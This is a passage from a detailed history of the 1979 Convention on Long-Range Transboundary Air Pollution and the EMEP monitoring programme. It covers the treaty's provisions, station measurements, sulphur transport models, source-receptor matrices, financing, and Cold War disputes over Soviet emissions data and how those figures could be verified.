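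The list also covers data on the damage attributable to long-range pollution. The negotiators added a footnote to the word "damage" stating that the convention "does not contain a rule on State liability as to damage", in the English text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1983). Without the footnote, a government might have feared that the shared data would be used as evidence in a compensation claim under the treaty. The footnote leaves the question of liability to general international law.

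In Article 9, the parties "stress the need" to implement EMEP, which was already running, but call joining it only desirable. They agree on the need for comparable or standardised measurement methods where possible. Monitoring stations remain under the jurisdiction of the country they are in, and the convention gives foreign inspectors no right to enter them. Countries must, however, make their calculation methods, including models, available to the other parties for periodic review, whether they report emissions by map square or fluxes across their borders.

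Article 10 sets up the Executive Body, in which all parties meet at least once a year. It can create working groups and uses EMEP's Steering Body for data collection and scientific cooperation. The Nordic countries gained from this because they could raise emission cuts again at every annual meeting.

### What the negotiators left out

Byrne quotes the legal scholar Rosencranz's verdict that the convention had "no numerical goals, limits, timetables, abatement measures or enforcement provisions". This slightly understates Article 6, which at least mentions technology, but is otherwise accurate. The convention contains no sanctions. If two parties disagree about what it means, Article 13 requires them to seek a solution by negotiation or any other method both accept, so either can refuse to go to court. A party may withdraw once the treaty has bound it for five years.

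A separate resolution accompanied the convention. According to the European Commission, it contained points that the parties could not agree to include in the binding text, including the completion of a document on reducing sulphur pollution. The resolution also committed the signatories to start applying the convention provisionally before it entered into force.

The memoirs in the UNECE history differ on whether the convention provided for later protocols. Sokolovsky writes that the compromise left reduction measures to separate protocols. Kakebeeke says that the negotiators deliberately included no article on protocols, because several Western countries did not want to consider widening the convention's scope. Björkbom adds that Norway and Sweden tried to get such a provision and failed. The convention's text supports Kakebeeke and Björkbom. It has an article on amendments (Article 12),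 which the parties must adopt by consensus, but none on protocols. Sokolovsky may be describing what his side expected to happen.

Opponents had avoided promising to negotiate emission cuts, but they had not ruled them out. Governments could still conclude a new treaty whenever they agreed on one, and Article 10 allows working groups on the "development" of the convention as well as its implementation.

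Byrne sees the convention's vagueness as an asset because it made the convention easy to join. This is persuasive for 1979. Britain, France and West Germany probably would not have joined a treaty with firm targets, and very likely neither would Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Nordic countries would have had a strict agreement without most of the countries whose sulphur was falling on them.

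### Ministers instead of a summit

During the drafting, the Soviet Union was still pressing for a European summit on the environment, where heads of government would sign the convention. Western governments did not want to give Brezhnev this success, and they argued that a single convention on air pollution was too little to justify such a meeting.

Soviet delegates then offered a second document, a declaration on low- and non-waste technology, meaning production methods that create less waste and reuse what is left. According to Sokolovsky, the Western delegations let the Senior Advisers try to write it because they hoped nobody could finish it in 1979. But a Soviet professor, G. A. Yagodin, chaired the working group and had the declaration ready at the same time as the convention. The European Commission's timetable shows how quickly this went. UNECE's annual session, which ended on 27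 April 1979, agreed on the drafts and on a high-level meeting in November. Legal and language experts settled the final wording in June.

The declaration required very little of the West, as it contained only recommendations. Western governments still refused a summit and sent ministers instead. This was close to what the Community's members had suggested to their NATO allies in March 1977.

UNECE's *Report of the High-Level Meeting within the Framework of the ECE* (1980) shows that governments gave the meeting different levels of importance. The meeting took place in Geneva from 13 to 15 November 1979, with a Swedish chairman and a Hungarian vice-chairman. V. Kirillin, a deputy head of the government, spoke for the Soviet Union. Norway, France and West Germany sent full ministers, while Britain sent a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest ministerial rank. Brezhnev and the leaders of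 East Germany, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria sent messages, but the report lists none from a Western head of government. The delegates adopted the convention, the resolution and the declaration by acclamation. They also asked UNECE to report the results to the next review meeting of the Helsinki Final Act, in Madrid, which gave Moscow an achievement to cite there.

### Signature and ratification

The convention received 35 signatures, from 34 states and the European Economic Community. Twenty-two states signed on 13 November 1979, the first day of signing, and the others signed with the Community the next day. The Soviet side accounts for three of the signatures, because Ukraine and Belarus had their own seats at the United Nations and signed separately. The total of 35 comes from the UN treaty record, the United Nations' *Convention sur la pollution atmosphérique transfrontière à longue distance*,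 which currently lists 31 states and the Community. Its notes add East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, which signed in 1979 and no longer exist. Other accounts differ. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Convention On Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution (LRTAP)*, for example, gives 32 countries, which matches the number of names currently listed in the UN record.

Six weeks later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. NATO had decided earlier in December to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and in 1980 the United States led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Countries continued to join the convention despite these tensions. The Soviet Union was the first to ratify it, on 22 May 1980, followed by Ukraine, Belarus and Hungary. In August 1980 Canada and the United States cited their signatures as a reason to negotiate over their own acid rain. The United States accepted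 the convention on 30 November 1981, during Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

The treaty's modest demands help to explain this. No government had to spend much to comply, and leaving would have meant giving up one of the few remaining contacts between the blocs. The resolution on provisional application probably also helped, because it let work proceed without waiting for parliaments. Britain ratified on 15 July 1982, together with six other Community members and the Community itself. Wetstone and Rosencranz found, however, that British officials still did not regard acidification as a serious problem at home.

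The convention needed 24 ratifications to enter into force. According to the dates in the United Nations record, Austria provided the 24th on 16 December 1982, and the treaty took effect ninety days later, on 16 March 1983. East Germany had ratified by then, but Czechoslovakia waited until December 1983 and Poland until July 1985.

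## 1977–1991: how the joint monitoring network worked

When the air convention took effect in March 1983, EMEP was already more than five years old. Its scientists had to tell governments how much pollution crossed their borders and where it came from. A rain sample alone cannot show this, because sulphur from Yorkshire and Silesia looks the same in the laboratory. The scientists therefore combined station measurements and national emission figures with a computer model, as the OECD's researchers had done.

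### Setting up the programme

The experts who met in Oslo from 3 to 5 December 1974 had only a first outline. Turning it into a programme that governments in both blocs could approve took two more years. UNECE's working party on air pollution gave the job to Leslie Reed's task force, which met in May and November 1976. On 31 August 1977 Janez Stanovnik opened the first session of the Steering Body, the committee of national delegates that runs EMEP.

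The delegates elected Toni Schneider of the Netherlands as chairman. In the UNECE history, he and a co-author list the points that were hard to settle beforehand. Governments had to choose the institutes that would coordinate the work and agree how to cooperate with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). They also had to decide what status the United States and Canada should have in a programme about Europe. The number of vice-chairmen was contentious too, and the delegates settled on four, from Hungary, Sweden, the Soviet Union and Britain. They planned a first phase of work for 1978 to 1980.

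Diplomatic formalities slowed the early sessions. Embassy or consular staff accompanied most of the national representatives, and UN practice required a report in English, French and Russian before a meeting could approve it. The scientists thought this a waste of time. After several formal confrontations with governments' permanent representatives, they won the right to approve their conclusions in English alone. Schneider, remembering old friends, says that the officers and the centres' staff worked out many political difficulties, which he does not specify, over vodka, usually in the hotel where the Soviet modellers stayed.

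### Two centres in Norway and one in Moscow

Three institutes shared the central work. The Norwegian Institute for Air Research, near Oslo, became the chemical centre, responsible for the quality and comparability of the measurements. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute in Oslo ran the Western modelling centre, and the Soviet weather service in Moscow ran the Eastern one.

One modelling centre could have done the calculations for the whole continent. According to Hov and Grennfelt's *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy*, Moscow got a second one because governments wanted a balance between East and West. It kept the role until after 2022. Having two centres also helped the science, because the two groups could compare their results.

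Rothschild argues that worries about national security and about sharing data with the enemy shaped both the network and the modelling. Brynjulf Ottar, the director of the air research institute, had led Norwegian defence research on the spread of war gases before he founded the institute in 1969. Poison gas and sulphur dioxide spread through the air in much the same way, and a detailed emission map also shows where a country's industry is.

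In November 1978, Gro Harlem Brundtland invited delegates to an informal meeting in Oslo. Because the Soviet Union would not report its emissions by map square, its delegate proposed that Moscow calculate how pollution spread inside the country. For each 150-kilometre stretch of the border, Moscow would then send Oslo the amounts of sulphur dioxide and sulphate that crossed it, at least every six hours, with Soviet sulphur listed separately from that of other countries. Oslo would send similar figures for pollution travelling east. According to Schneider, a simpler procedure later replaced this one.

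### From the sampler to the published table

A basic EMEP station needs little more than a pump, some filters and a rain collector, but choosing its site takes more care. *Introduction to the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)*, written by scientists at the chemical centre (Tørseth, Aas and colleagues, 2012), describes the siting rules. The original rules followed WMO recommendations and placed stations in the countryside, away from large factories and main roads, because one station has to represent a whole region.

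The pump draws air through a filter that catches sulphate particles and an absorbent that traps sulphur dioxide. The collector beside it gathers rain and snow. Each sample normally covers one day, a compromise between cost and usefulness. Hourly chemical analysis would be impractical for sulphate, but a weekly sample could mix pollution that the wind brought from several countries.

A national laboratory then measures how much sulphur each sample contains. If 20 cubic metres of air passed through the filters in a day and the chemists find 100 micrograms of sulphur, the average concentration was 5 micrograms per cubic metre. For rain, EMEP weights the annual average concentration by the amount of rain in each sample. Suppose that 1 millimetre falls on Monday with 4 milligrams of sulphur per litre, and 9 millimetres fall on Tuesday with 1 milligram per litre. A millimetre of rain on a square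 metre of ground is one litre, so the two days together deposit 4 + 9 = 13 milligrams of sulphur per square metre in 10 litres of water. The weighted average is 1.3 milligrams per litre, while a simple average of the two days would give 2.5.

The laboratory sent its results to the chemical centre, where staff checked, stored and published them. For each station and day, staff at the Western modelling centre traced the air's path over the previous four days and assigned the sample to one of eight sectors, such as south-west or east, or marked it undecided. Readers of the tables could then see whether a station's most polluted days came with air from a particular direction.

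In EMEP's first years, some national laboratories sent their results late or incomplete. Schneider blames this more than the centres' own work for the faults in the early reports. By 2012, stations reported their data about a year and a half after taking the samples.

### Making the laboratories agree

If one country's laboratory always measured a fifth too little, the map would show a false drop in pollution at the border. The chemical centre tested for such errors with intercomparisons, or "round robins", in which many laboratories analysed the same samples and the organisers compared the results.

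Alcamo and Bartnicki (1986), in *Atmospheric Computations to Assess Acidification in Europe*, summarise a talk that explains how the modellers used the results. Anton Eliassen of the Western modelling centre gave the talk at a meeting in Warsaw in September 1985. Each laboratory received a scaling factor *A*:

$$q = A\,q_0$$

Here $q_0$ is the laboratory's result and $q$ the correct value. A laboratory that reports 4 units for a sample containing 5 has a factor of 1.25, and the modellers can multiply its other results by the same number. This works only if the laboratory is wrong by the same proportion each time. Eliassen and his co-authors thought it often was.

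A test with prepared samples cannot detect a leaking pump or a collector that loses part of the rain. EMEP therefore also holds field intercomparisons, in which several institutes bring their equipment to one station and measure the same air at the same time. Schneider credits the round robins with making the data much more comparable. But as late as 1985, Eliassen's group attributed some odd results for sulphate particles to measurement problems that the tests had exposed.

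Experts from the chemical centre also visited stations, where they could check how the staff took and handled samples and whether nearby pollution was affecting them. Schneider says some Eastern bloc governments were reluctant to allow these visits in the early days, but does not name the governments. Without a visit, the centre could confirm that an Eastern laboratory analysed a test sample correctly, but had to rely on the country's word about the station that collected its real samples.

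The Soviet Union also had few stations that were useful for checking a model. At the Warsaw meeting, Janna Mikhailova of Moscow's Institute of Applied Geophysics said that her group compared its calculations with aircraft measurements and with a few ground stations near the border. Such stations help measure pollution entering and leaving a country, but they provide much less information about pollution in the interior. In 2012, Tørseth and colleagues still wanted more sites in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia, and around the Mediterranean.

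### Following a parcel of air

The Western centre began running its transport model at the start of 1978. The model covered 28 European countries with a grid of squares 150 kilometres wide. For each grid point, at six-hour intervals, it traced the arriving air back along the wind for 96 hours, then followed the same parcel forward and calculated what happened to the sulphur in it. This meant calculating 1,460 such paths a year for each grid point.

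The parcel is a column of well-mixed air one kilometre high. It gains sulphur from the sources it passes over and loses sulphur to the ground, and on the way some of the sulphur dioxide turns into sulphate. Two equations keep the account:

$$\frac{Dq}{Dt} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\frac{Q}{h} - \left(\frac{v_d}{h} + k_t + k_w\right) q$$

$$\frac{Ds}{Dt} = \beta\,\frac{Q}{h} + k_t\,q - \kappa\,s$$

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two concentrations change within the moving parcel. The values are from Eliassen's talk.

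| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $q$, $s$ | sulphur per cubic metre of air, as sulphur dioxide and as sulphate | results of the calculation |
| $Q$ | sulphur emissions per square metre of ground per second | from the emission map |
| $h$ | height of the mixed air | 1,000 metres |
| $\alpha$ | share of emissions that lands in the source's own grid square | 0.15 |
| $\beta$ | share of emissions that leaves the source already as sulphate | 0.05 |
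| $v_d$ | dry deposition velocity of sulphur dioxide | 0.8 centimetres per second |
| $k_t$ | rate at which sulphur dioxide turns into sulphate | 0.000002 per second, or 0.7% an hour |
| $k_w$ | rate at which rain removes sulphur dioxide (zero in dry weather) | 0.00003 per second, or about 11% an hour |
| $\kappa$ | rate at which sulphate reaches the ground, wet and dry together | 0.000004 per second, or 1.4% an hour |

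If a power station in England releases 100 tonnes of sulphur on a dry day, the model deposits 15 tonnes in the same grid square and treats 5 tonnes as airborne sulphate and 80 tonnes as sulphur dioxide. Each hour, dry deposition removes 2.9 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, and conversion to sulphate removes another 0.7 per cent. After 24 hours in a moderate wind, the parcel of air is 600 kilometres away and contains 34 tonnes of sulphur as sulphur dioxide and 11 tonnes as sulphate. About 40 tonnes have come down on the way, many of them into the North Sea.

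If the parcel then meets six hours of rain over southern Norway, its sulphur dioxide drops from 34 to 14 tonnes, the same proportional loss as over the whole dry day before. Nearly 20 tonnes reach the ground, which fits what Norwegian scientists had observed about the rain on their southern hills.

Both equations are linear, so doubling emissions doubles deposition. In the model, British sulphur did not affect what happened to Polish sulphur, so the modellers could calculate the deposition from each country's emissions separately and add the results. This simplifies the chemistry, because sulphur dioxide in cloud can use up the hydrogen peroxide that oxidises it, and after that more gas does not produce proportionately more acid.

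In another version of the model, the height of the mixed air varied and the conversion rate changed with the seasons, from 0.7 per cent an hour in midwinter to 2.2 per cent in midsummer. In a trial for 1980, this version's results matched the measurements significantly better.

### How well the models matched the measurements

Eliassen's group compared the model's calculations with measurements for 58 months, from January 1978 to October 1982. They found reasonable agreement, slightly weaker for sulphate in rain than for the two pollutants in air. The model tended to overestimate high concentrations of sulphur dioxide and underestimate low ones. At the Danish station DK5, the measured average was 5.3 micrograms per cubic metre, and the model gave 5.7. The model also reproduced how the concentration varied with wind direction, which is a harder test than matching the average because different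 countries lie in different directions.

The group then tried to detect a fall in emissions from the measurements. They ran the model with 1978 emissions for every year, so that only the weather changed. If real emissions fell, the measured concentration $q_o$ should have dropped relative to the calculated one, $q_c$, roughly in step with emissions $Q$:

$$\frac{(q_o/q_c)_n}{(q_o/q_c)_{1978}} \approx \frac{Q_n}{Q_{1978}}$$

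The subscript $n$ stands for a later year. At the British station UK2, sulphur dioxide in the air and sulphate in the rain broadly followed the decline that Britain had reported, but sulphate particles were more erratic. Britain was a convenient test case because it had accurate annual figures. The method could in principle expose a government that claimed cuts it had not made, if a reliable station stood where that country's pollution dominated the air.

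The Moscow model was similar, with one layer of air and wind and rain data updated every six hours. Mikhailova explained that the aircraft flights needed to measure the fluxes directly would have cost 5 to 7 million roubles a year and would not have shown where the pollution came from. Her group's calculations came within a factor of two to three of the measurements, a wide margin, but one she considered no worse than the accuracy of the measurements.

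Her group also compared its model's results with Oslo's. The correlation between their monthly deposition figures was 0.974 for April 1980, 0.948 for July and 0.948 for September, where 1 is the maximum. The two centres therefore agreed closely on which places received more sulphur. But the correlation can be high even if one model's figures are consistently twice the other's, and two models with similar equations can share the same mistakes.

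### Norway's sulphur in 2000

The most influential result was the source–receptor matrix, a table showing how much of each country's emissions falls on every other country. David Simpson of the Norwegian Meteorological Institute calls the OECD study's version a "blame" matrix in his slides (Simpson, in *EMEP MSC-W model*). EMEP extended the calculation to all of Europe. According to Schneider, many governments had reservations at first and accepted the approach only after long discussion.

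The matrix for 2000, which UNECE reprints from an EMEP report, shows how to read such a table. By then the modellers had refined the calculation considerably. In that year 74,300 tonnes of sulphur fell on Norway:

| Source | Sulphur falling on Norway (tonnes) | Share of Norway's total | Share of the source's own emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 13,300 | 18% | 2.3% |
| Germany | 6,400 | 9% | 1.5% |
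| Poland | 6,200 | 8% | 0.8% |
| Russia | 5,900 | 8% | 0.6% |
| Norway | 3,700 | 5% | 28% |
| All other countries | 18,800 | 25% | |
| Sources at sea | 10,400 | 14% | |
| "Other" | 9,600 | 13% | |

Eliminating all of Norway's own emissions would have reduced its deposition by only 5 per cent. Halving Britain's emissions would have reduced Norway's deposition by 6,650 tonnes, or 9 per cent. No single foreign country could have solved Norway's problem, so a treaty with many members suited it better than a bargain with Britain.

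The last column changes slowly because it depends mainly on geography and weather. Norway and Sweden together received 4.1 per cent of Britain's sulphur in 2000, close to the OECD study's figure of just under 4 per cent for 1974. Over the same period the amount fell from about 100,000 tonnes to 24,000, chiefly because Britain was emitting much less. The percentages are close partly by luck, since the models differed, but the match suggests that the early estimate was roughly right.

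### What the matrix cannot prove

Measurements can confirm a country's total far better than they can confirm the table's division of it among sources. If the modellers attributed 3,000 tonnes too much to Britain and 3,000 too little to Poland, Norway's total would still be right. In *An Approach to Uncertainty of a Long Range Air Pollutant Transport Model*, Alcamo and Bartnicki (1985) made this point about EMEP's model, noting that nobody can readily observe how much of one country's sulphur lands in one place over a year. Sorting measurements by wind direction helps for short periods but becomes difficult over longer ones. They added that modellers can adjust uncertain values until the results fit the data, which hides the uncertainty without removing it.

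Joseph Alcamo of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna and Jerzy Bartnicki of Warsaw's meteorological institute estimated the Oslo model's errors by running it many times with slightly different inputs. In the early version, an uncertainty of 20 per cent in the model's fixed values, such as the deposition velocity, led to an error of 15 to 22 per cent in total sulphur deposition (Alcamo and Bartnicki (1987), in *A framework for error analysis of a long-range transport model*). In a later version, such uncertainties caused errors of only 7 to 8 per cent.

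The wind could matter more, because the later version moved all pollution with the wind at about 1,500 metres, although much of it travels lower. When Alcamo and Bartnicki repeated the calculation with winds from ten heights, the resulting uncertainty was 2.5 per cent for one source-receptor pair and 19 per cent for another. For 30 such pairs, *The Uncertainty of Atmospheric Source-Receptor Relationships in Europe* (Alcamo and Bartnicki, 1990) put the combined effect of all the errors it considered at between 10 and 30 per cent. If a similar range applied to Britain's entry in the 2000 table, the typical error would be between 1,300 and 4,000 tonnes. Britain would very probably still come first among the countries, but the table could not establish the order of Germany, Poland and Russia.

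Their range excludes two important kinds of error: mistakes in the equations and wrong national emission totals. If a government understates its emissions by 30 per cent, the model understates its contribution to every neighbour by 30 per cent. Measurements might reveal that some sulphur was missing from the account, but the country responsible would be hard to identify if several lay upwind.

The matrix is not evidence of harm either, because the 74,300 tonnes are a national total and the damage depends on which soils and lakes they fell on. It also contains no rule for who should cut emissions or pay. A British delegate could accept every number in it and still argue that cleaning up power stations cost too much.

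### Paying for the centres

Each country paid for its own stations and laboratories, so only the central work needed shared funding. UNEP met part of the costs of the two Norwegian centres through the first two phases, and the Moscow centre had separate funding. The Nordic countries and the Soviet Union also supported the centres, and several other governments made voluntary contributions. The governments that had most wanted the programme were thus paying for results that everyone could use.

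After what Schneider called "many intensive discussions", the parties replaced this arrangement in September 1984 with a protocol on EMEP's long-term financing, the first protocol to the convention. The protocol, which took effect in January 1988, made contributions compulsory for European members that joined it and voluntary for the United States and Canada.

The parties based the shares on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, which depends mainly on national income. In 2004, the European Community paid about 3.3 per cent, and the European member states divided the rest in proportion to their UN rates, which added up to 41.6 per cent. Norway's rate was 0.646 per cent, so it owed about 1.5 per cent of the budget, or $32,240. Germany paid $487,520, Britain $276,270 and Russia $59,890. The total was $2.14 million, which was small compared with the cost of cleaning a single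 large power station. Nine countries that belonged to the convention had not joined the protocol and owed nothing.

The scale took no account of how much a country polluted or how much pollution it received. That probably made agreement easier, because governments did not have to accept the matrix before paying for it. It also gave the centres a more predictable income. The review *Acid rain and air pollution* calls the financial support under the protocol "fundamental" to developing the monitoring.

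Even with a regular budget, the Eastern centre in Moscow lacked the computing power for detailed transport models, and its budget was in a currency that Western suppliers would not accept. Schneider and his fellow officers asked for help, and after what he calls "some quiet and some not so quiet diplomacy" a small part of the budget became convertible. The plan was to buy a modern portable computer in the West so that Moscow could exchange its results with Oslo.

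American export controls then complicated the delivery of the computer to Moscow. The United States restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union because they could have military uses, and the restriction applied even to a programme in which the American government took part. Schneider recalls serious negotiations among several governments before the machine could be sent, but he gives neither the date nor the make.

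## 1978–1991: what the Soviet bloc reported and what it kept secret

American export controls delayed the delivery of one computer, but the Soviet Union withheld the map of its emissions that EMEP needed throughout the Cold War. According to Valentin Sokolovsky in the UNECE history, the Soviet Union had no difficulty reporting its total sulphur dioxide emissions, but it would not report gridded emissions, the amounts released in each square of a map, because these would have shown a hostile alliance where its industry was.

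### What a map of emissions gives away

Anyone with an emission figure can estimate how much fuel was burned. A government that reports 50,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year for a thinly populated grid square is reporting 25,000 tonnes of sulphur. If the local coal contains 2 per cent sulphur, plants there burn about 1.25 million tonnes of it a year, roughly enough for a 400-megawatt power station. Because few people live nearby, most of the electricity probably goes to industry, and the next year's figure would show whether output was growing.

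The emissions figures for each EMEP square had limited military value. A square was 150 kilometres wide, slightly larger than Wales, which was too large to help aim a missile. American reconnaissance satellites had also been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so Washington almost certainly knew about the biggest plants. But photographs gave little idea of how much coal a plant burned in a year, and figures for every square would have amounted to a rough survey of Soviet heavy industry.

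Sokolovsky claims that the United States probably had similar reservations. He infers this because the Americans later ratified the convention but made no commitment to finance EMEP in the long term or to submit the distribution of their emissions. The inference is weak because EMEP's calculations covered Europe, so its modellers had no pressing need to know where in the United States emissions occurred. *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (di Primio 1996), a study of the convention's data for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, also found that the United States had a practically perfect record of reporting its national totals.

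Sokolovsky's claim is better supported if he means only that both sides kept environmental data secret. In *Climate and Beyond*, a collection edited by Westermann and Rohr (2015), the historian Elena Aronova writes that much of the environmental research the military supported after the Second World War produced data that stayed classified or ended up in reports few people could obtain. But the armed forces were mostly interested in subjects such as the oceans, earthquakes and the weather, and she gives no example involving factory emissions.

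### Fluxes instead of a map

A national total could not replace the map, because the share of a plant's sulphur that leaves the country depends on where the plant is. With the values in Oslo's model, a power station 100 kilometres from the border would send about 76% of its sulphur across it in dry weather, with a steady wind of 7 metres per second blowing straight towards the border. A station 1,200 kilometres from the border would send about 25% across in the same conditions. Two countries with the same total emissions could therefore differ threefold in how much sulphur they exported.

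The Soviet proposal of November 1978 got round this by keeping both the map and the calculation in Moscow, which would send Oslo only the border fluxes. The flux through one 150-kilometre stretch of the border is a simple product:

$$F = c\,u\,h\,L$$

Here $c$ is the sulphur in each cubic metre of air, $u$ the speed of the wind across the border, $h$ the height of the polluted layer and $L$ the length of the stretch. With 5 micrograms per cubic metre, a wind of 5 metres per second and a layer one kilometre high, 3.75 kilograms of sulphur cross the stretch every second, or 81 tonnes in six hours. The Western centre could then take the sulphur that Moscow had calculated for a given place and time on the border, assign it to a parcel of air there, and follow the parcel west.

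The separate listing of Soviet sulphur mattered because some of the sulphur drifting west from Belarus had earlier drifted east from Poland. Without the separate listing, the modellers would have attributed all of it to the Soviet Union.

Sokolovsky recalls that Soviet, Norwegian and American experts discussed the proposal in Oslo. He gives no date, but he probably means Brundtland's informal meeting of November 1978. The Soviet specialists could point out that they had already tested their model on the spread of radioactive material from nuclear weapons tests. The experts concluded that results from the two centres could be compared, and they suggested wording for an article on data exchange.

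Article 8 of the convention, in di Primio's paraphrase, accepts either "emissions of air pollutants from grid units of agreed size" or fluxes across borders, so the Soviet Union could keep the locations of its emissions secret and still comply in full. The first three protocols on emissions, beginning with the 1985 protocol that set a sulphur target, offered the same choice.

Besides detail, the West gave up a way to check that the Soviet figures were complete. Under Article 9 the parties could review the Soviet equations, but they could not see the map to which Soviet officials applied them. If those officials had left a large smelter off the map, its sulphur would have been missing from both the total and every flux, so the two sets of figures would still have agreed.

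Until 1991 the Moscow centre calculated fluxes for the Soviet Union's allies as well. Sokolovsky does not explain whether those governments wanted to hide their own maps or were following Soviet practice. East Germany, at least, had its own secrecy policy, under which its council of ministers classified environmental data in November 1982, a few months before the convention came into force.

In 1981 the Norwegian Institute for Air Research made its own estimates of how population and sulphur dioxide emissions were spread over the EMEP grid. Population is a fair guide to where people burn fuel for heating, but a poor guide to where smelters are. The nickel works on the Kola peninsula, close to the Norwegian border, released very large amounts of sulphur in a region where few people lived.

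### What a station downwind can show

Outsiders could test a country's reported emissions by comparing the model's prediction for a station with the station's measurements. Suppose a station receives 100 units of sulphur a year, half of them from one upwind country. If that country reports only 60 per cent of its emissions, the model predicts 30 units from it and 50 from everywhere else, and the shortfall of 20 units ought to attract attention. If the country reports 90 per cent, the model predicts 95 units in total, which most modellers would have regarded as a good match.

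In general, if a country supplies a share $s$ of the sulphur at a station and the comparison has an error of $u$, the smallest understatement that stands out is about

$$f_{\min} = \frac{u}{s}$$

Alcamo and Bartnicki estimated an error of 10 to 30 per cent from the model alone, so an overall error of 20 per cent is realistic and 10 per cent is optimistic.

| Country's share of the sulphur at the station | Smallest visible understatement, 20% error | Smallest visible understatement, 10% error |
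|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 25% | 80% | 40% |
| 8% | none | none |

The last row is close to Russia's share of Norway's sulphur in 2000. A country with that share at a station could have reported zero emissions without creating a gap larger than the error. A useful check on the Soviet Union required measurements from places where Soviet sulphur dominated, such as eastern Finland, on days when the wind blew from the east. The wind blows from the east on a minority of days in Europe, so there are fewer samples to average.

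Adding up emissions and deposition for the whole continent does not help much in detecting concealed emissions. Whatever Europe emits must either come down there or blow away. In 1978 Brynjulf Ottar, who had led the OECD study, estimated that about a fifth left the area, and natural sources add only a few per cent to Europe's emissions. By the mid-1990s, the convention's European members had reported emitting a total of 52.9 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1980, so about 42 million tonnes should have come down in the region. If Eastern governments had concealed another 5 million tonnes, more than some countries emitted, the expected deposition would have been 46 million tonnes, or under 10 per cent more. Nobody could measure a continent's deposition that accurately, because researchers also had to use models to estimate most of the dry deposition and nearly everything that fell into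 the sea.

### Checking a claimed reduction

Changes in emissions are easier to check than totals, because a sampler that always catches a fifth too little still shows the right trend. If a country that supplies half of a station's sulphur claims a 30 per cent cut but has made none, the model will predict a 15 per cent fall at the station that the measurements do not show.

Averaging several years of data reduces random errors but does not remove them. If they are 20 per cent in a single year, they are about 9 per cent in a five-year average and about 13 per cent in the difference between two such averages. The missing 15 per cent would then be suspicious but not proof, and the modellers would want to see the same pattern at other stations.

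EMEP's scientists looked for trends in measurements from 1979 to 1988, using stations that had at least six years of data, each with samples on more than 70 per cent of days. Di Primio reports that sulphur dioxide in the air fell significantly in Britain, France, southern Scandinavia and parts of Germany, with falls of at least 20 to 40 per cent in Britain and France. A separate comparison with model runs showed that concentrations had dropped where the reported emission cuts should have lowered them.

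Elsewhere in Europe, the stations in the analysis showed no significant trend. This is weak evidence against Eastern governments, because their emissions may not have fallen much yet and Eastern Europe had few stations. The test therefore worked best on the governments that were already the most open about their emissions.

A percentage target also creates a loophole that monitoring stations cannot close. If a government leaves the same smelter out of its figures every year, both the starting and final totals are too low, but the percentage cut may be about right. Changing only the starting total, however, changes the percentage. If a country reports 100 units for 1980 and 75 for a later year, its reported cut is 25 per cent. Even an honest revision of the 1980 figure to 110 would raise that to 32 per cent, although the air would be no cleaner. The quality of the figures therefore mattered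 most for 1980, the base year of the first sulphur target.

### Fuel statistics and satellites

Outsiders could also check reported emissions against fuel use, which did not depend on the weather. Governments calculated most of their emissions this way themselves, because only a few large plants measured emissions in their chimneys continuously. They multiplied the fuel burned by an emission factor, the amount of sulphur dioxide that a tonne of that fuel releases. An outsider could do the same calculation with published energy statistics.

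For coal, the emission factor depends mainly on the sulphur content. Ten million tonnes of coal can release 200,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide if the sulphur content is 1 per cent, and 300,000 if it is 1.5 per cent. Some sulphur also stays in the ash, in an amount that depends on the coal and the boiler. An outsider who knew exactly how much brown coal East Germany burned could still be wrong by half about its emissions. Even so, a government that wanted to hide a large part of its sulphur emissions would have had to falsify its energy statistics every year to match.

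The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which published di Primio's study, had made estimates of this kind from international statistics. Its estimates for 1980 agreed well with the national figures that governments reported in the mid-1990s. Its estimates for 1985 were generally higher than the reported figures, which was to be expected because they did not account for pollution controls installed after 1980.

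This is the best evidence that the revised 1980 figures are sound for both East and West. It does not support the unrevised figures, and the check was not fully independent, because international bodies get most of their energy statistics from national governments.

Satellites that could detect sulphur dioxide from large power stations and smelters came only after the Cold War, in the mid-1990s and 2000s. An American satellite instrument mapped the gas from the eruption of El Chichón in Mexico in 1982, but that volcano threw millions of tonnes of it high into the atmosphere within days. During the Cold War, the alternative was to fly measuring equipment along the border, which Janna Mikhailova's group in Moscow had rejected as too expensive.

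### Missing years and revised totals

The Soviet baseline came from 1980, the first year of a new system for collecting emissions data. According to Peterson's *The Air*, the Soviet weather service began collecting these figures that year under two broad headings, stationary sources and transport. It had started monitoring the air in cities in the mid-1960s and had checked 534 of them by 1988, but measurements of the air people breathed cannot be added up into a national emissions total. New collection systems usually miss some sources at the start, so there is reason to doubt the baseline even if no one lied.

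Most parties to the convention reported their sulphur emissions for 1980 and from 1985 onwards, but the records from 1981 to 1984 have many gaps. Ten of the 20 European countries that had joined the sulphur protocol had a complete series for 1980 to 1993. Even those countries usually reported their figures about two years late.

Some of the problems with the data had causes other than Eastern secrecy. Under the protocol, annual figures were due only from the year it took effect for each country, and governments had no common method for calculating them. Small sources such as domestic stoves were hard to count. The modellers needed a figure for every year, so they filled the gaps by interpolating between reported years or extrapolating beyond them. Readers of the published transport tables might mistake these estimates for governments' own figures.

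Governments also kept revising figures they had already reported. Di Primio compared successive reports and found that most countries' 1985 estimates of their 1980 emissions differed considerably from their later ones. The Eastern European figures changed the most. Some of the early totals seemed to come from incomplete inventories or unsuitable methods. By the 1993 and 1995 reports, most of the 1980 figures had stopped changing.

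The first figures for 1985 were higher than the later ones in all but one case, sometimes by a large margin. If governments had mainly been hiding pollution, one would expect the first figures to be too low. They dated from 1985 itself, before anyone had a full year's fuel statistics, and officials may have guessed too high. The figures for 1990 barely changed between reports, probably because governments had by then been producing them for a decade.

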